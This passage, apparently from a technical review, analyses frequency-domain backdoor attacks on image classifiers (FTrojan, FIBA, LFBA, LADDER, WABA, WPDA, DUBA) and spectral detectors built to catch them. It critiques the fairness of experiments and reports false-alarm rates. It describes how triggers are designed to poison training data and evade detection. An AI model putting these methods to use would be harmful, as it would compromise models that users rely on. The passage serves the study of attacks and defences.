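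When Wang and colleagues raised the constant that sets the trigger's amplitude from 1 to 50, the success rate became high once the constant passed a certain level. They chose 30 to 50 partly so that the trigger would withstand filtering. They used a poisoning rate of 5%, but 1% also gave a high success rate on both datasets, and 0.1% was enough on CIFAR-10.

They also planted the backdoor without changing any labels. To do this, they distorted the images so that their real content was harder to learn, then added a stronger trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 97.7% of images, and clean accuracy was 84.9%. They did not test a patch under the same conditions.

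### Choosing frequencies by the network's sensitivity

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, choose trigger frequencies by measuring a network's sensitivity to them, whereas Wang and colleagues picked their defaults by hand. They first train a clean network. For each frequency, they add a weak wave of that frequency to a batch of images and record how many the network misclassifies. To poison an image, they overwrite the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive with fixed values. They then train a second network on the poisoned data. Their attacker trains the model for the victim, so this is a case of full control.

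The trigger occupies many more frequencies than FTrojan's. Its share of the spectrum ranges from about 1% for some networks on ImageNet to almost 20% for some on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded on 99.4% of images at 1% poisoning and 85.1% at 0.4%, but only 1.5% at 0.1%. Clean accuracy at 1% poisoning was 94.4%, compared with 93.9% for the clean network, another sign that differences this small mean little.

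They tested the value of the sensitivity map by replacing the most sensitive frequencies with random ones or with the least sensitive ones. On ImageNet at 1% poisoning, the most sensitive frequencies gave a success rate of 87.7%, two random sets gave 53.9% and 56.9%, and two sets of the least sensitive frequencies gave 22.6% and 0.3%. The comparison with random frequencies is reasonably fair because the PSNR was close to 47 decibels in each case. The two least sensitive sets had PSNRs of 51.2 and 31.2 decibels, so the first trigger was much fainter than the others and the second much stronger. At 2% poisoning, the stronger trigger succeeded on 92.8% of images, so a network can learn a trigger at frequencies to which it is normally least sensitive if the change is large enough.

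Another of their experiments suggests that an exact match between map and network is less important. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using trigger frequencies chosen for three other networks. At 0.4% poisoning, these triggers succeeded on 93.6% to 95.2% of images, at least as often as the trigger made for the ResNet-18. The training runs were not identical, so the triggers made for other networks may not be better. But an attacker who knew only roughly which frequencies networks respond to would apparently have succeeded just as often.

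### Mixing the amplitude spectra of two images

The Fourier transform, a relative of the cosine transform, describes each wave in an image by its amplitude (its strength) and its phase (where its peaks fall). The position of edges and objects depends mostly on phase. In *FIBA*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) use an ordinary photograph as the trigger and mix part of its low-frequency amplitude, typically 15%, into a medical image. They leave the medical image's phase unchanged, so its outlines stay in place. The resulting pixel changes depend on both images, whereas FTrojan adds the same texture every time.

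One experiment compared FIBA with a white 6×6 patch on photographs of eight categories of skin lesion. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training images, trained a ResNet-50 and repeated the process on three splits of the data. The patch succeeded on 99.85% of images and FIBA on 99.53%. Clean accuracy was 86.07% with the patch, 85.43% with FIBA and 86.15% for an unpoisoned network, but the standard deviations were around half a point. A patch less than 3% of the image's width was therefore at least as reliable as FIBA. It was also smaller than any of the patches that Abad and colleagues tested, many of which failed. The higher poisoning rate and a training procedure that did not freeze most of the network may both have helped.

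FIBA did better than the patch when the network had to label every pixel. In CT scans of kidneys, Feng and colleagues wanted the network to label tumour pixels as healthy kidney when the trigger was present. FIBA achieved this for 71.4% of tumour pixels and the patch for 59.0%. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the patch corrupting the meaning of the pixels it covers. Distance could also be a factor, since the patch has to affect the network's output at a tumour elsewhere in the scan, while FIBA changes the whole scan. The patch's result had a standard deviation of 18 points between splits, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

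After ordinary backdoor training, amplitude mixing activated the backdoor in 83% of cases even when the photograph mixed in was not the chosen one, a problem that patches mostly avoid. Feng and colleagues reduced this to 7% by adding correctly labelled training images mixed with other photographs. This made FIBA's training procedure more complicated than the patch's, and an attacker who could only supply data could carry out only part of it.

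*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) extended amplitude mixing to vision-language models, which write text about images. It lists a patch baseline for only one captioning model. On that model, amplitude mixing succeeded on 99.6% of images in one dataset and 89.3% in another, compared with 99.9% and 99.2% for the patch.

### Are frequency-domain triggers less visible?

Some frequency-domain triggers lack FTrojan's large advantage in PSNR. Hammoud and Ghanem compiled scores for several attacks, measuring some themselves and taking others from an earlier paper.

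| Trigger | PSNR, CIFAR-10 | PSNR, ImageNet | SSIM, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 25.7 dB | 27.0 dB | 0.992 |
| FTrojan | 41.0 dB | 44.9 dB | 0.994 |
| FIBA | 19.4 dB | 18.1 dB | 0.808 |
| Most sensitive frequencies | 43.2 dB | 47.3 dB | 1.000 |

FIBA scores worse than the patch on every measure here. Most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies, so mixing in a modest share of another image's low-frequency amplitude can change many pixels substantially, for instance by making the whole picture lighter or darker. A viewer who had never seen the original might not notice this, but PSNR still reflects the full pixel difference.

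Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, report a similar result for a trigger that sets selected cosine coefficients to chosen values and leaves labels correct. Its success rate was above 90%. On CIFAR-10, its PSNR was 24.1 decibels, about the same as that of Wang and colleagues' white block, and its SSIM was 0.902, lower than the block's. Yue, Liang and colleagues call the trigger invisible, but on these scores it is no closer to the original image than the white block is.

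On ImageNet, the patch's SSIM score is almost the same as FTrojan's, although its PSNR is 18 decibels lower. SSIM averages similarity over many small windows, and a patch in one corner leaves nearly all of them unchanged.

The scores for FTrojan on ImageNet are also inconsistent between papers, since Wang and colleagues' SSIM was only 0.727. There is a plausible reason for SSIM to fall on large photographs. In a window of the image, the part of the score that compares local patterns is

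$$1-\frac{v}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C}$$

where v is the variance of the change, σx² and σy² are the variances of the original and altered windows, and C is a constant, normally (0.03 × 255)², or about 58.5. In a busy window the variances are large and a faint texture barely affects the score. In a smooth window, such as a piece of sky, the texture is the only structure present and the score drops.

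But the score should not drop as far as 0.727. Wang and colleagues' PSNR of 37.7 decibels corresponds to a mean squared error of about 11. Even a completely flat photograph would then score about 1 − 11/(11 + 58.5), or 0.84, and real photographs should score higher. Wang and colleagues may have used different constants or a different brightness scale. Hammoud and Ghanem's score of 0.994 is closer to what the formula predicts, although their PSNR suggests that they used a fainter version of the trigger. The 0.727 score is therefore weak evidence that FTrojan visibly damages large photographs. Only a test with viewers would settle that, but Wang and colleagues relied on example pictures and computed scores.

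### How fair are the comparisons?

The patch's success rate varies far more between papers than that of the frequency-domain triggers.

| Experiment | Poisoning rate | Success, patch | Success, frequency trigger | Clean accuracy, patch | Clean accuracy, frequency trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, FTrojan | 5% | 94.80% | 99.97% | 86.01% | 86.05% |
| Wang and colleagues, traffic signs, FTrojan | 5% | 84.98% | 99.25% | 96.51% | 96.63% |
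| Hammoud and Ghanem, CIFAR-10, FTrojan | 5% | 65.36% | 99.10% | 87.13% | 91.64% |
| Feng and colleagues, skin lesions, FIBA | 10% | 99.85% | 99.53% | 86.07% | 85.43% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, the patch had a success rate of 65% in one paper and 95% in another at the same poisoning rate, and Tajalli and colleagues measured 100% with both a ResNet and a vision transformer. The 65% result therefore reflects the particular patch and training run more than patches in general.

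The evidence that FTrojan works reliably on CIFAR-10 is stronger because it doesn't come only from FTrojan's designers. Hammoud and Ghanem, who were promoting a rival attack and had no reason to favor FTrojan, measured attack success rates of 99.1% with a VGG-19 and 100% with a ResNet-18. The claim that FTrojan works better than a patch still rests largely on its designers' word.

Hammoud and Ghanem's table is also the only one in which clean accuracy is much higher with the frequency-domain trigger, but the difference may come from the training rather than the trigger. They took the results for four of the competing attacks from an earlier paper. Those four, which include the patch at 87%, all have clean accuracies below 90%, while FTrojan, FIBA, WaNet and their own attack are all above 90%. They state that the training setup was the same, but the triggers alone don't easily explain such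 a sharp split.

Wang and colleagues tuned their own trigger more than the patch. They tried several frequencies and amplitudes on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the datasets they then used to compare the attacks, but they report only one size, colour and position for the patch. Their patch was 12.5% of the image's width, larger than any that Abad and colleagues tried. Yet Abad and colleagues' best patches reached 99% with less than half the poisoning rate and most of the network frozen. A better patch or a different training procedure might have removed most of the five-point gap on CIFAR-10.

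The white block, however, changed the image far more than FTrojan's texture did. To match FTrojan's PSNR of 40.9 decibels, a 4×4 patch could brighten each of its pixels by only about 18 levels out of 255. Wang and colleagues did not test a patch that faint. If such a patch failed, that would be much stronger evidence for FTrojan's superiority than a success rate a few points above that of a bright white square.

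Which trigger works better can also depend on the network. Wang and colleagues used six convolutional layers for traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Their unpoisoned network reached 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is low by later standards. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists 93.7% for a ResNet-18 and 96.6% for a vision transformer. In its experiments at 1% poisoning, the BadNets patch was especially effective on VGG-19, while faint attacks such as WaNet were generally weaker there than on networks with shortcuts. Hammoud and Ghanem found the same weakness in their own trigger, which at 0.4% poisoning on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 85.1% of images with a ResNet-18 but only 1.6% with a VGG-19. They think a faint signal fades as it passes through many layers unless shortcuts carry it forward. The difference had disappeared at 1% poisoning, so a comparison at 5% would not show it.

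Ordinary training steps can also interfere with a patch. Wu and colleagues noticed that networks sometimes failed to fit BadNets' poisoned training images even though the backdoor worked well in testing. They suspect that random cropping, a common way to vary training images, had cut the small patch out of some poisoned images. Cropping may shift a texture that covers the whole image but can't remove it.

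These problems matter more because some experimenters did not repeat their runs. Feng and colleagues used three splits and Abad and colleagues five repetitions, but the FTrojan comparison and Hammoud and Ghanem's main tables give single figures with no measure of spread. Chance alone could explain a gap of one or two points, though it is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap on traffic signs.

Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because they thought inconsistent settings were making comparisons unfair and sometimes leading to false conclusions. It provides shared code for 16 attacks, including BadNets and FTrojan, and a common procedure for preparing data, training and scoring. The main evaluation runs 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four networks, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Wu and colleagues are independent of FTrojan's designers, and a matched comparison of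 BadNets and FTrojan would require little more than running the code. But their more detailed experiments on the choice of poisoned images, the position of the trigger and the design of the network test BadNets alongside other attacks and omit FTrojan.

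## Experiments with low-frequency and wavelet triggers

FTrojan's middle- and high-frequency trigger is vulnerable to blurring and JPEG compression. In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a light blur cut FTrojan's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.8% to 6.5%. They and others therefore put their triggers in low frequencies, which blurring and compression mostly preserve.

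### Band, magnitude and visibility

The move has a cost, since a small low-frequency change is easily lost among the ordinary differences between photographs. Suppose coefficient k varies across photographs with standard deviation σₖ, independently of the others, and the trigger adds δₖ to it. The best linear test for the trigger then separates triggered images from clean ones by d standard deviations, where

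$$d^2=\sum_k \frac{\delta_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

In the idealised 1/f² photograph described earlier, σ is about 100 at coefficient (4, 4) and 14 at (28, 28). Adding 30 to each coefficient gives a d of 0.3 at the low frequency and 2.1 at the high one. To match the high-frequency d, the low-frequency trigger would have to add about 214, which lowers its PSNR by 17 decibels and shades some pixels by 13 levels. Such gradual shading might be visible in a clear sky. These figures are only a guide because networks are not linear tests, but they show why an attacker can't freely combine a durable band, a small magnitude and low visibility.

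Qiao and colleagues argue more optimistically that low frequencies can hide a trigger because they already contain so much of the image. This is partly right, but the image variation at those frequencies hides the trigger from the network as well as from viewers. To show that the trigger is invisible, they offer example pictures and computed scores, but they did not test it on viewers.

### Searching for low-frequency triggers

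The LFBA attack assumes an attacker who can poison the data but knows nothing about the victim's network. It searches roughly the lowest 18% of the spectrum for a few coefficients and an amount to add to each. To score a candidate trigger, the attacker briefly trains a stand-in network on poisoned images, then adds the network's error on those images to the size of the change the trigger makes. The attacker looks for the trigger with the lowest total.

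Qiao and colleagues' search algorithm draws each candidate trigger at random and keeps it only if it beats the current best. They call this simulated annealing, but it is closer to plain random search, because simulated annealing normally accepts some worse candidates early on to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. If random search is enough to find a working trigger, good low-frequency triggers are probably not rare.

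Combining the two aims in a single objective requires choosing how much weight to give each. In *LADDER* (NDSS 2025), Liu, Qiao and colleagues, an overlapping group, showed that this can be difficult. When they optimised a pixel trigger by gradient descent, it switched from faint and ineffective to strong and effective within a narrow range of weights, and repeated runs in that range differed widely.

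LADDER scores each trigger separately on three measures: the stand-in network's error, the size of the change, and the distance of the chosen coefficients from zero frequency. It starts with a population of random triggers and creates new ones by recombining and altering them. One trigger dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. The search favours triggers that no other dominates, then those closest to the attacker's preferred scores.

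The stand-in networks were VGGs and most of the victims were ResNets. A separate CIFAR-10 test used four architectures, including a vision transformer, and every pairing of stand-in and victim gave a success rate above 99%. Using the same architecture for both therefore mattered little, as Hammoud and Ghanem also found.

Both papers used a 5% poisoning rate and compared their triggers with a BadNets patch. They have four datasets in common, including CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

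| Dataset | Success, patch | Success, LFBA | Success, LADDER | Accuracy lost, patch | Accuracy lost, LFBA | Accuracy lost, LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 96.67% | 99.97% | 99.93% | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.24% | 99.88% | 99.99% | 1.09 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 97.82% | 99.90% | 99.54% | 2.70 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| CelebA | 99.35% | 99.91% | 99.90% | 2.66 | 0.41 | −0.37 |

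The accuracy columns give percentage points lost on clean images, and the negative value is a small gain. Each paper also used a fifth dataset. On handwritten digits, the patch succeeded on 99.99% of images and LFBA on 99.72%. On photographs of house numbers, LADDER succeeded on 99.77% and the patch on 99.14%.

The patch results in the table are identical in the two papers, so they count as one comparison with a patch. Another baseline, FIBA, has a success rate on CIFAR-10 of 68.8% in the first paper and 97.6% in the second, although its clean accuracy is identical in both. The low-frequency triggers beat the patch by only one to three points on most datasets, and neither paper reports the variation between training runs.

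Image quality differs more. PSNR was 43.5 to 46.3 decibels for LFBA and 44.2 to 48.6 for LADDER, compared with 41 to 42 for FTrojan and 27 to 37 for the patch. The patch's highest score, 36.7 decibels on CIFAR-10, is probably wrong, because Liu and colleagues also report the typical size of the patch's pixel changes, which corresponds to about 26 decibels.

On another score, LPIPS, the patch did better than LADDER in one case. LPIPS compares two images using the responses of a trained network, and lower is better. On Tiny-ImageNet, the patch scored 0.0006 and LADDER scored 0.0010.

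### Why FTrojan's low-frequency triggers did worse

These success rates seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose low-frequency versions of FTrojan succeeded on 14% to 84% of images. The triggers were about equally strong, so a difference in magnitude is unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

Liu and colleagues measure the size of a change as the square root of its energy, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, they report a size of 0.485 for FTrojan's default trigger, which uses two frequencies. A version with only one frequency, as in Wang and colleagues' sweep, would have about half the energy and a size of about 0.34. LADDER's trigger has a size of 0.318. It changes three coefficients in each of the red, green and blue channels by an average of about 27 on the 0 to 255 scale, close to FTrojan's 30.

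Liu and colleagues compared low-, middle- and high-frequency triggers of equal magnitude on CIFAR-10. Each trigger was random noise added to nine coefficients in that part of the spectrum.

| Size of the change | Success, low | Success, middle | Success, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.12% | 99.96% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 95.89% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 99.04% | 100% | 100% |

Low-frequency triggers are harder to learn than other triggers of the same size, as Wang and colleagues found, but a larger change to the image removes most of this disadvantage. Their advantage appears after filtering, compression and brightening, when the low-frequency noise still worked on 82% to 97% of images and the other noise on no more than 42%.

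The choice of coefficients seems to explain part of the remaining difference. Random low-frequency noise succeeded on 86% of images at a size of 0.25 and 96% at 0.5, while the trigger LADDER found by search reached almost 100% at 0.318. Wang and colleagues picked their positions by hand.

But the search can't fully explain why LADDER's triggers worked and Wang and colleagues' low-frequency triggers failed. Liu and colleagues also ran LADDER without the score for the stand-in network's error, so the search never tested whether a network could learn its triggers. The resulting trigger still succeeded on 94.8% of images, with a size of only 0.202. Wang and colleagues' triggers may have failed partly because they altered only the colour components, or because of the network they were used on. That network had six layers and 87% clean accuracy, whereas on CIFAR-10 LADDER attacked a ResNet with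 93%. No one has run the two kinds of trigger on the same network with the same channels, so the contribution of each difference is unknown.

Removing the score for size, by contrast, let the trigger grow to 3.51, eleven times its usual size, and raised its success rate on processed images from 82.5% to 93.8%. Its success rate before processing stayed close to 100%. An attacker can therefore make a low-frequency trigger more durable by strengthening it, but this lowers the PSNR by about 21 decibels.

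### Blending coarse wavelet coefficients

Wavelets can also set the scale of a trigger. WABA, the attack in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, mixes the coarse part of a second image into each photograph, with a weight of 40% in the main experiments. The second image was either an average of ten pictures from different classes or a set of strips cut from those pictures.

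In the wavelet decomposition, the trigger occupies only the approximation band, but that band covers a wide range of scales. Two levels of decomposition reduce a 256-pixel-wide image to a 64-pixel-wide approximation, which could be halved six more times. The trigger can therefore contain structures of several sizes, from a few pixels to the whole frame, but not the finest details.

The WABA experiments used two collections of aerial photographs, UCM (2,100 images in 21 classes) and AID (10,000 images in 30 classes), and trained on half of each. On a ResNet-18, the strip version succeeded on 88.8% of UCM images and 97.6% of AID images, compared with 45.1% and 93.6% for a white square.

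The large gap on UCM may be due more to the training than to the square. The network had only 1,050 training images and 15 passes through them, and it seems not to have learned the square properly. Its clean accuracy fell from 95.7% to 83.7%, as one would expect if many of the poisoned images acted as mislabelled data. With WABA's strips, clean accuracy was 93.8%.

These success rates are also not directly comparable with those of other attacks. The poisoning rate was 30%, and the designers counted any wrong answer on a triggered image as a success, even if it was not the class they had assigned, so ordinary mistakes raised the score. This effect is probably strongest in their tests on networks that label every pixel, where patches succeeded on about 16% of pixels with some networks. That may be little more than the usual error rate. WABA succeeded on about 85% of pixels, which is too many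 for ordinary mistakes to explain.

The attack's designers call it invisible but report no PSNR. An average of ten unrelated pictures has little contrast, so blending it in at 40% mainly reduces the photograph's coarse contrast. If the photograph's brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, the PSNR is about 23 decibels, roughly the same as for Wang and colleagues' white block. The designers acknowledge a difference in "visual style", which someone who had never seen the original might take for haze or a different camera setting.

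### Choosing wavelet packets from the dataset

Wavelet packets split the detail bands as well as the coarse approximation, so two levels produce 16 bands of equal size and three levels produce 64. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) used this finer division in *WPDA* to choose where to put a trigger. They divided the bands into groups of four and selected one from each group, leaving out the lowest-frequency band because changes there are easy to see. This gave four bands for CIFAR-10 and 16 each for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

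To find the most informative band in each group, they averaged each band's coefficients over the training set and took the absolute value. This measure is doubtful because detail coefficients are positive about as often as they are negative, so even a band full of strong edges can average close to zero. Averaging the squared coefficients would have measured the band's energy. The main experiments also don't compare the selected bands with randomly chosen ones, so it is unclear whether the selection helped.

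In the poisoned training images, Song and colleagues replaced the content of each selected band with a constant derived from a cartoon picture. In test images, they instead added the constant to the original content.

In the main result, WPDA succeeded on 98.1% of test images with a ResNet and 77.5% with a VGG when only two of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisoned. On the ResNet, the BadNets patch reached 0.7% and WABA 5.9%. With four poisoned images, WPDA reached 81.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.0%, about the same as with the other attacks.

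The advantage mostly disappeared with more poisoned images. With the ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%, WPDA reached 100%, WABA 99.2% and the patch 74.7%. With a VGG on Tiny-ImageNet, the patch reached 98.9%, WABA 98.5% and WPDA 96.0%.

Several things besides the choice of bands could explain the result with two images. Song and colleagues adjusted WPDA's strength to the dataset and the poisoning rate, and at the lowest rate they made the trigger stronger in testing than in training. A patch might also have done better if it had been brighter in testing than in training, but they did not report matching strength across attacks. Emptying the selected bands also removed whatever might have obscured the trigger in the training images.

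WPDA occupies several bands, but its range of scales is narrow. Setting all the coefficients in a packet to one constant produces stripes that repeat every few pixels. On CIFAR-10, the stripes from the four selected packets have wavelengths of only two and four pixels, apart from effects at the image's edges. The test trigger is therefore a fixed, fine texture, much like FTrojan's, and has nothing as broad as WABA's coarse shapes.

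### Triggers in the finest detail

WaveAttack generates its trigger in the high-frequency part of a wavelet transform, so it changes only fine detail even though the transform covers multiple scales. This hides the change well but makes the trigger vulnerable to blurring.

Designers have also chained the cosine and wavelet transforms. They take the cosine transform of an image's colour channels, apply a wavelet transform to the high-frequency coefficients and mix another picture into the diagonal detail band only. The trigger is therefore confined to one wavelet band of coefficients that were already high-frequency, rather than spread over more scales.

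If the wavelet transform runs directly on the grid of cosine coefficients, its "detail" measures rapid changes from one coefficient to the next, which correspond to position in the image rather than to how fine its features are. With the Haar wavelet, about two thirds of the energy of a random change to the diagonal band would fall in the bottom right quarter of the image, so the result would partly resemble a faint corner patch.

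### Do several scales help?

The formula for d is a reason to doubt that spreading a trigger over scales makes it easier to learn. For a fixed total energy E, d² can't exceed E divided by the smallest σ², and a trigger reaches that limit by putting all its energy where photographs vary least. In the earlier example, splitting the energy equally between coefficients (4, 4) and (28, 28) gives a d of 1.5, compared with 2.1 when all of it goes into (28, 28).

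Splitting the trigger across frequencies could still help it survive processing that removes one band. If a blur erased the high-frequency half, the split trigger would keep a d of 0.2, while the trigger placed entirely at the high frequency would keep nothing. But a trigger placed entirely at the low frequency would keep 0.3. An attacker who knew which processing to expect would do better with a single band, so any benefit of using several scales should appear mainly when the processing is unpredictable.

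An experiment with WABA on UCM comes closest to a direct test. It compared blending the second image into the coarse band, into the detail bands, and directly into the pixels, which changes every band. The blending weight was 40% in each case.

| Second image | Success, coarse only | Success, detail only | Success, all bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten pictures | 73.33% | 64.10% | 71.33% |
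| Strips | 88.76% | 89.13% | 91.24% |

Using every band made little difference, and with 1,050 test images, chance alone could account for gaps of two or three points. The all-band trigger also changes the image more than either of the others, which gives it an advantage in this comparison, so the lack of a clear gain is slight evidence against the idea that more scales help. Detail-only blending lowered clean accuracy, which was 74.5% with the averaged picture, compared with at least 92% for the other two methods.

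A second WABA experiment varied the number of decomposition levels. On UCM, attack success fell from 80.7% with one level to 34.4% with five. On AID, it stayed between 96% and 98% up to five levels, then dropped to 44.0% with eight. Adding levels narrows the range of coarse structures in the trigger but also reduces its energy. In a photograph with a 1/f² power spectrum, each twofold range of scales contains about the same amount of energy, so a trigger confined to three of seven such ranges would have less than half the energy of one that covers all seven. The designers did not raise the blending weight to compensate.

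Two tests that varied the number of coefficients have the same problem, because the extra coefficients added strength as well as variety. Qiao and colleagues raised LFBA's success on traffic signs from 77% to 92.8% by using four coefficients instead of one, with the same cap on each. In the longer preprint of *LADDER*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) allowed between one and twenty coefficients, and larger numbers made the trigger more effective but also changed the image much more.

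Liu and colleagues also let LADDER search the whole spectrum, so it could combine coarse and fine components. On CIFAR-10, this version succeeded on 99.94% of unprocessed images, compared with 99.95% for the low-frequency version, but it was far less robust to image processing. Allowing the search to use several bands did not by itself produce a trigger with useful redundancy, though three coefficients per channel left little room for it.

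None of these experiments separates the effect of using several scales from that of choosing a better band or a stronger signal. An experiment that did would need to fix the energy of the change to the image, find the best single band, and compare it with triggers that divide the same energy among two or more bands, using repeated training runs and the same image processing for every trigger. Without that comparison, the success of a wavelet trigger is not evidence that multi-scale structure makes triggers work better.

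## Tests of detectors that read an image's frequency spectrum

A spectral detector can screen training images before a network is trained on them, or photographs before they reach a trained classifier. Most such detectors need no access to the classifier. Zeng and colleagues built one after finding the high-frequency excess described earlier, and several later attackers have tried to evade it.

### Training without known triggers

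Zeng and colleagues assumed a defender who has clean images but no examples of the attacker's trigger. They trained a detector to separate the cosine spectra of clean images from those of copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blends. The detector for 32-pixel images was a network with six convolutional layers, but a linear detector, which takes a weighted sum of the coefficients, was enough for the 224-pixel PubFig faces.

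The tests used triggers missing from the detector's training set, including the BadNets white square, a watermark, a Hello Kitty blend and two kinds of optimised perturbation. The detector found an average of 98.5% of the triggered images across 20 combinations of trigger and dataset. The white square was the hardest trigger to find on every dataset, with detection rates of 90.50% on CIFAR-10, 92.55% on German traffic signs and 96.94% on PubFig.

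The same approach applied to raw pixels found only 1.38% of the white squares on CIFAR-10, probably because the network failed to learn the task. It flagged about 1.9% of clean images, slightly more than its share of patched ones. The cosine transform is reversible, so the pixels contain all the information in the spectrum, and a network trained on images with white blocks should be able to find a white square. The result is therefore weak evidence that a patch conspicuous in the spectrum can escape a pixel detector. The result for one of the optimised perturbations, designed to be invisible to people, is more informative. The pixel detector found 56% of those images and the spectral detector 99.99%.

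The network was not trained on the test triggers, but its designers used them to choose its depth. On CIFAR-10, they started with a linear detector and added layers until the detection rate was satisfactory for every trigger. The linear version flagged 28% of images with the white square and 21% of clean ones. Networks with three layers found up to 75% of the squares, and the six-layer network found 90.5%. For the other optimised perturbation, the detection rate was 98% with three layers, 93% with four, 83% with five and 100% with six. These swings suggest that the reported figures partly reflect the choice of a lucky training run. Some of the alterations used in training also closely resemble the test triggers. One is a white block of random size and position, which is almost a BadNets patch.

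### How many alarms are false

Zeng and colleagues report detection rates and overall accuracy but not false-alarm rates. These follow from the other two figures because half of each test set was clean. If r is the detection rate and a the accuracy, the false-alarm rate is

$$f = 1 + r - 2a$$

For the white square on CIFAR-10, this gives 1 + 0.905 − 2 × 0.941 = 0.023, or 2.3% of clean images. The other triggers on CIFAR-10 give the same figure, as expected if every test used the same clean images. The rate is 12.1% on the traffic signs and 1.4% for most triggers on PubFig.

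Because clean images far outnumber poisoned ones in most training sets, most flagged images can be clean even at a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. If 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisoned, 500 would contain the white square. The detector would flag about 452 of them and about 1,139 of the 49,500 clean images, so only 28% of the flagged images would be poisoned. At 10% poisoning, the share would be 81%. On the traffic signs, where the false-alarm rate is higher, it would be 7% at 1% poisoning and 46% at 10%.

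False alarms are less of a problem when cleaning a training set than when screening photographs sent to a classifier in use. Discarding 1,139 good images does little harm to the training set. The 48 poisoned images that the detector missed are a bigger worry. They make up about 0.1% of what is left, and FTrojan worked on CIFAR-10 at that poisoning rate, although a small patch might not. Suppose instead that a service screens 100,000 photographs a day, ten of which contain the square. The detector would raise about 2,300 alarms a day, and nine of them would be genuine.

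With a stricter threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more triggers. Zeng and colleagues report results at only one threshold, so it is unclear how well the detector could balance these two errors.

### Moving the detector to another dataset

A defender may not have enough clean images of the right kind to train a detector, so Zeng and colleagues tested a detector trained on CIFAR-10 on German traffic signs. It caught 99.61% of the signs with a white-square trigger, more than the detector trained on traffic signs did, but it also flagged 63% of the clean signs. If 1% of the signs were poisoned this way, fewer than one in sixty of those it flagged would contain the trigger.

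They then tuned it on 100 clean traffic signs and 100 altered images made from them. Tuning cut false alarms to about 17% for most triggers, while detection of the white square fell only to 95.95%, but detection of the Hello Kitty blend fell from 96.18% to 45.67%. They attribute this drop to the large difference between the two datasets.

Results were worse on a collection of Chinese traffic signs. The false-alarm rate was 76% for the CIFAR-10 detector and 71% for the one trained on German signs. Tuning on 100 clean Chinese signs reduced these rates to 25% and 33%. A detector trained on both original datasets had a false-alarm rate of 61% before tuning and 29% after.

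Zeng and colleagues conclude that high-frequency artifacts are universal enough for a detector to transfer between datasets. The detection rates support this, but the false alarms show that what the detector learned about normal images does not transfer. Power spectra fall more steeply in some photograph collections than in others, so a detector trained on one dataset can flag clean images from another because of an amount of fine detail that is ordinary there.

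### A trigger without the high-frequency excess

Zeng and colleagues also tested their detector against the smooth trigger, which they built from changes that push a trained classifier towards one class. With 10% of CIFAR-10's training images poisoned, the trigger succeeded on 97.25% of images. Clean accuracy was 84.54%, compared with 85.50% for the unpoisoned network.

Blurring existing triggers worked less well. Patches and natural pictures passed through a low-pass filter succeeded on an average of 75.54% of images, and clean accuracy fell to 76.29%. The smooth trigger reached a success rate of around 95% after one pass through the training data, when the network's training accuracy was still below 30%. This is probably largely because it was built from patterns that a classifier already associated with the target class. The filtered triggers weren't built this way, so the comparison doesn't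 show how much harder low-frequency patterns are to learn in general.

On the traffic signs, the original detector detected 55.31% of images with a smooth trigger, well below its rate for the white square. It was still useful because it flagged only about one in nine clean signs. Rejecting the flagged images would have cut the attack success rate from 97.86% to 40.97%.

Retraining recovered much of the lost detection. After training on images with the smooth trigger, the detector found 85.53% of such images, and its false-alarm rate was still about 13%. Rejecting flagged images then cut the attack success rate to 13.27%. On CIFAR-10, a detector retrained in the same way was 82.49% accurate at telling images with the smooth trigger from images without it. It also found 89.37% of images with filtered triggers that it had not seen.

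The choice of retraining examples mattered. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the detector on a filtered pattern instead, it classified images containing that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed on the other filtered triggers and on the smooth one. They suggest that images with the smooth trigger are better examples because the detector places them closer to clean images, so a detector that learns to tell the two apart can also handle more obvious cases.

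A real defender would not have the attacker's trigger to train on, so the 89.37% result for unseen filtered triggers is better evidence of general protection than the results for the smooth trigger. However, those filtered triggers were also the weaker attacks. The experiments do not show whether a detector retrained on one optimised smooth trigger would detect a different one.

### Triggers designed to be hidden in both pixels and spectrum

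Later designers tried to hide triggers from both people and spectral detectors. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, criticise the smooth trigger for leaving visible traces. Their attack, DUBA, builds a multi-scale trigger by inserting fine detail from a second picture at two levels of a wavelet transform. It then mixes the result with the clean image in the Fourier and cosine domains to bring the spectrum back towards normal. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, DUBA succeeded on 99.98% of images, and clean accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.91% for an unpoisoned network.

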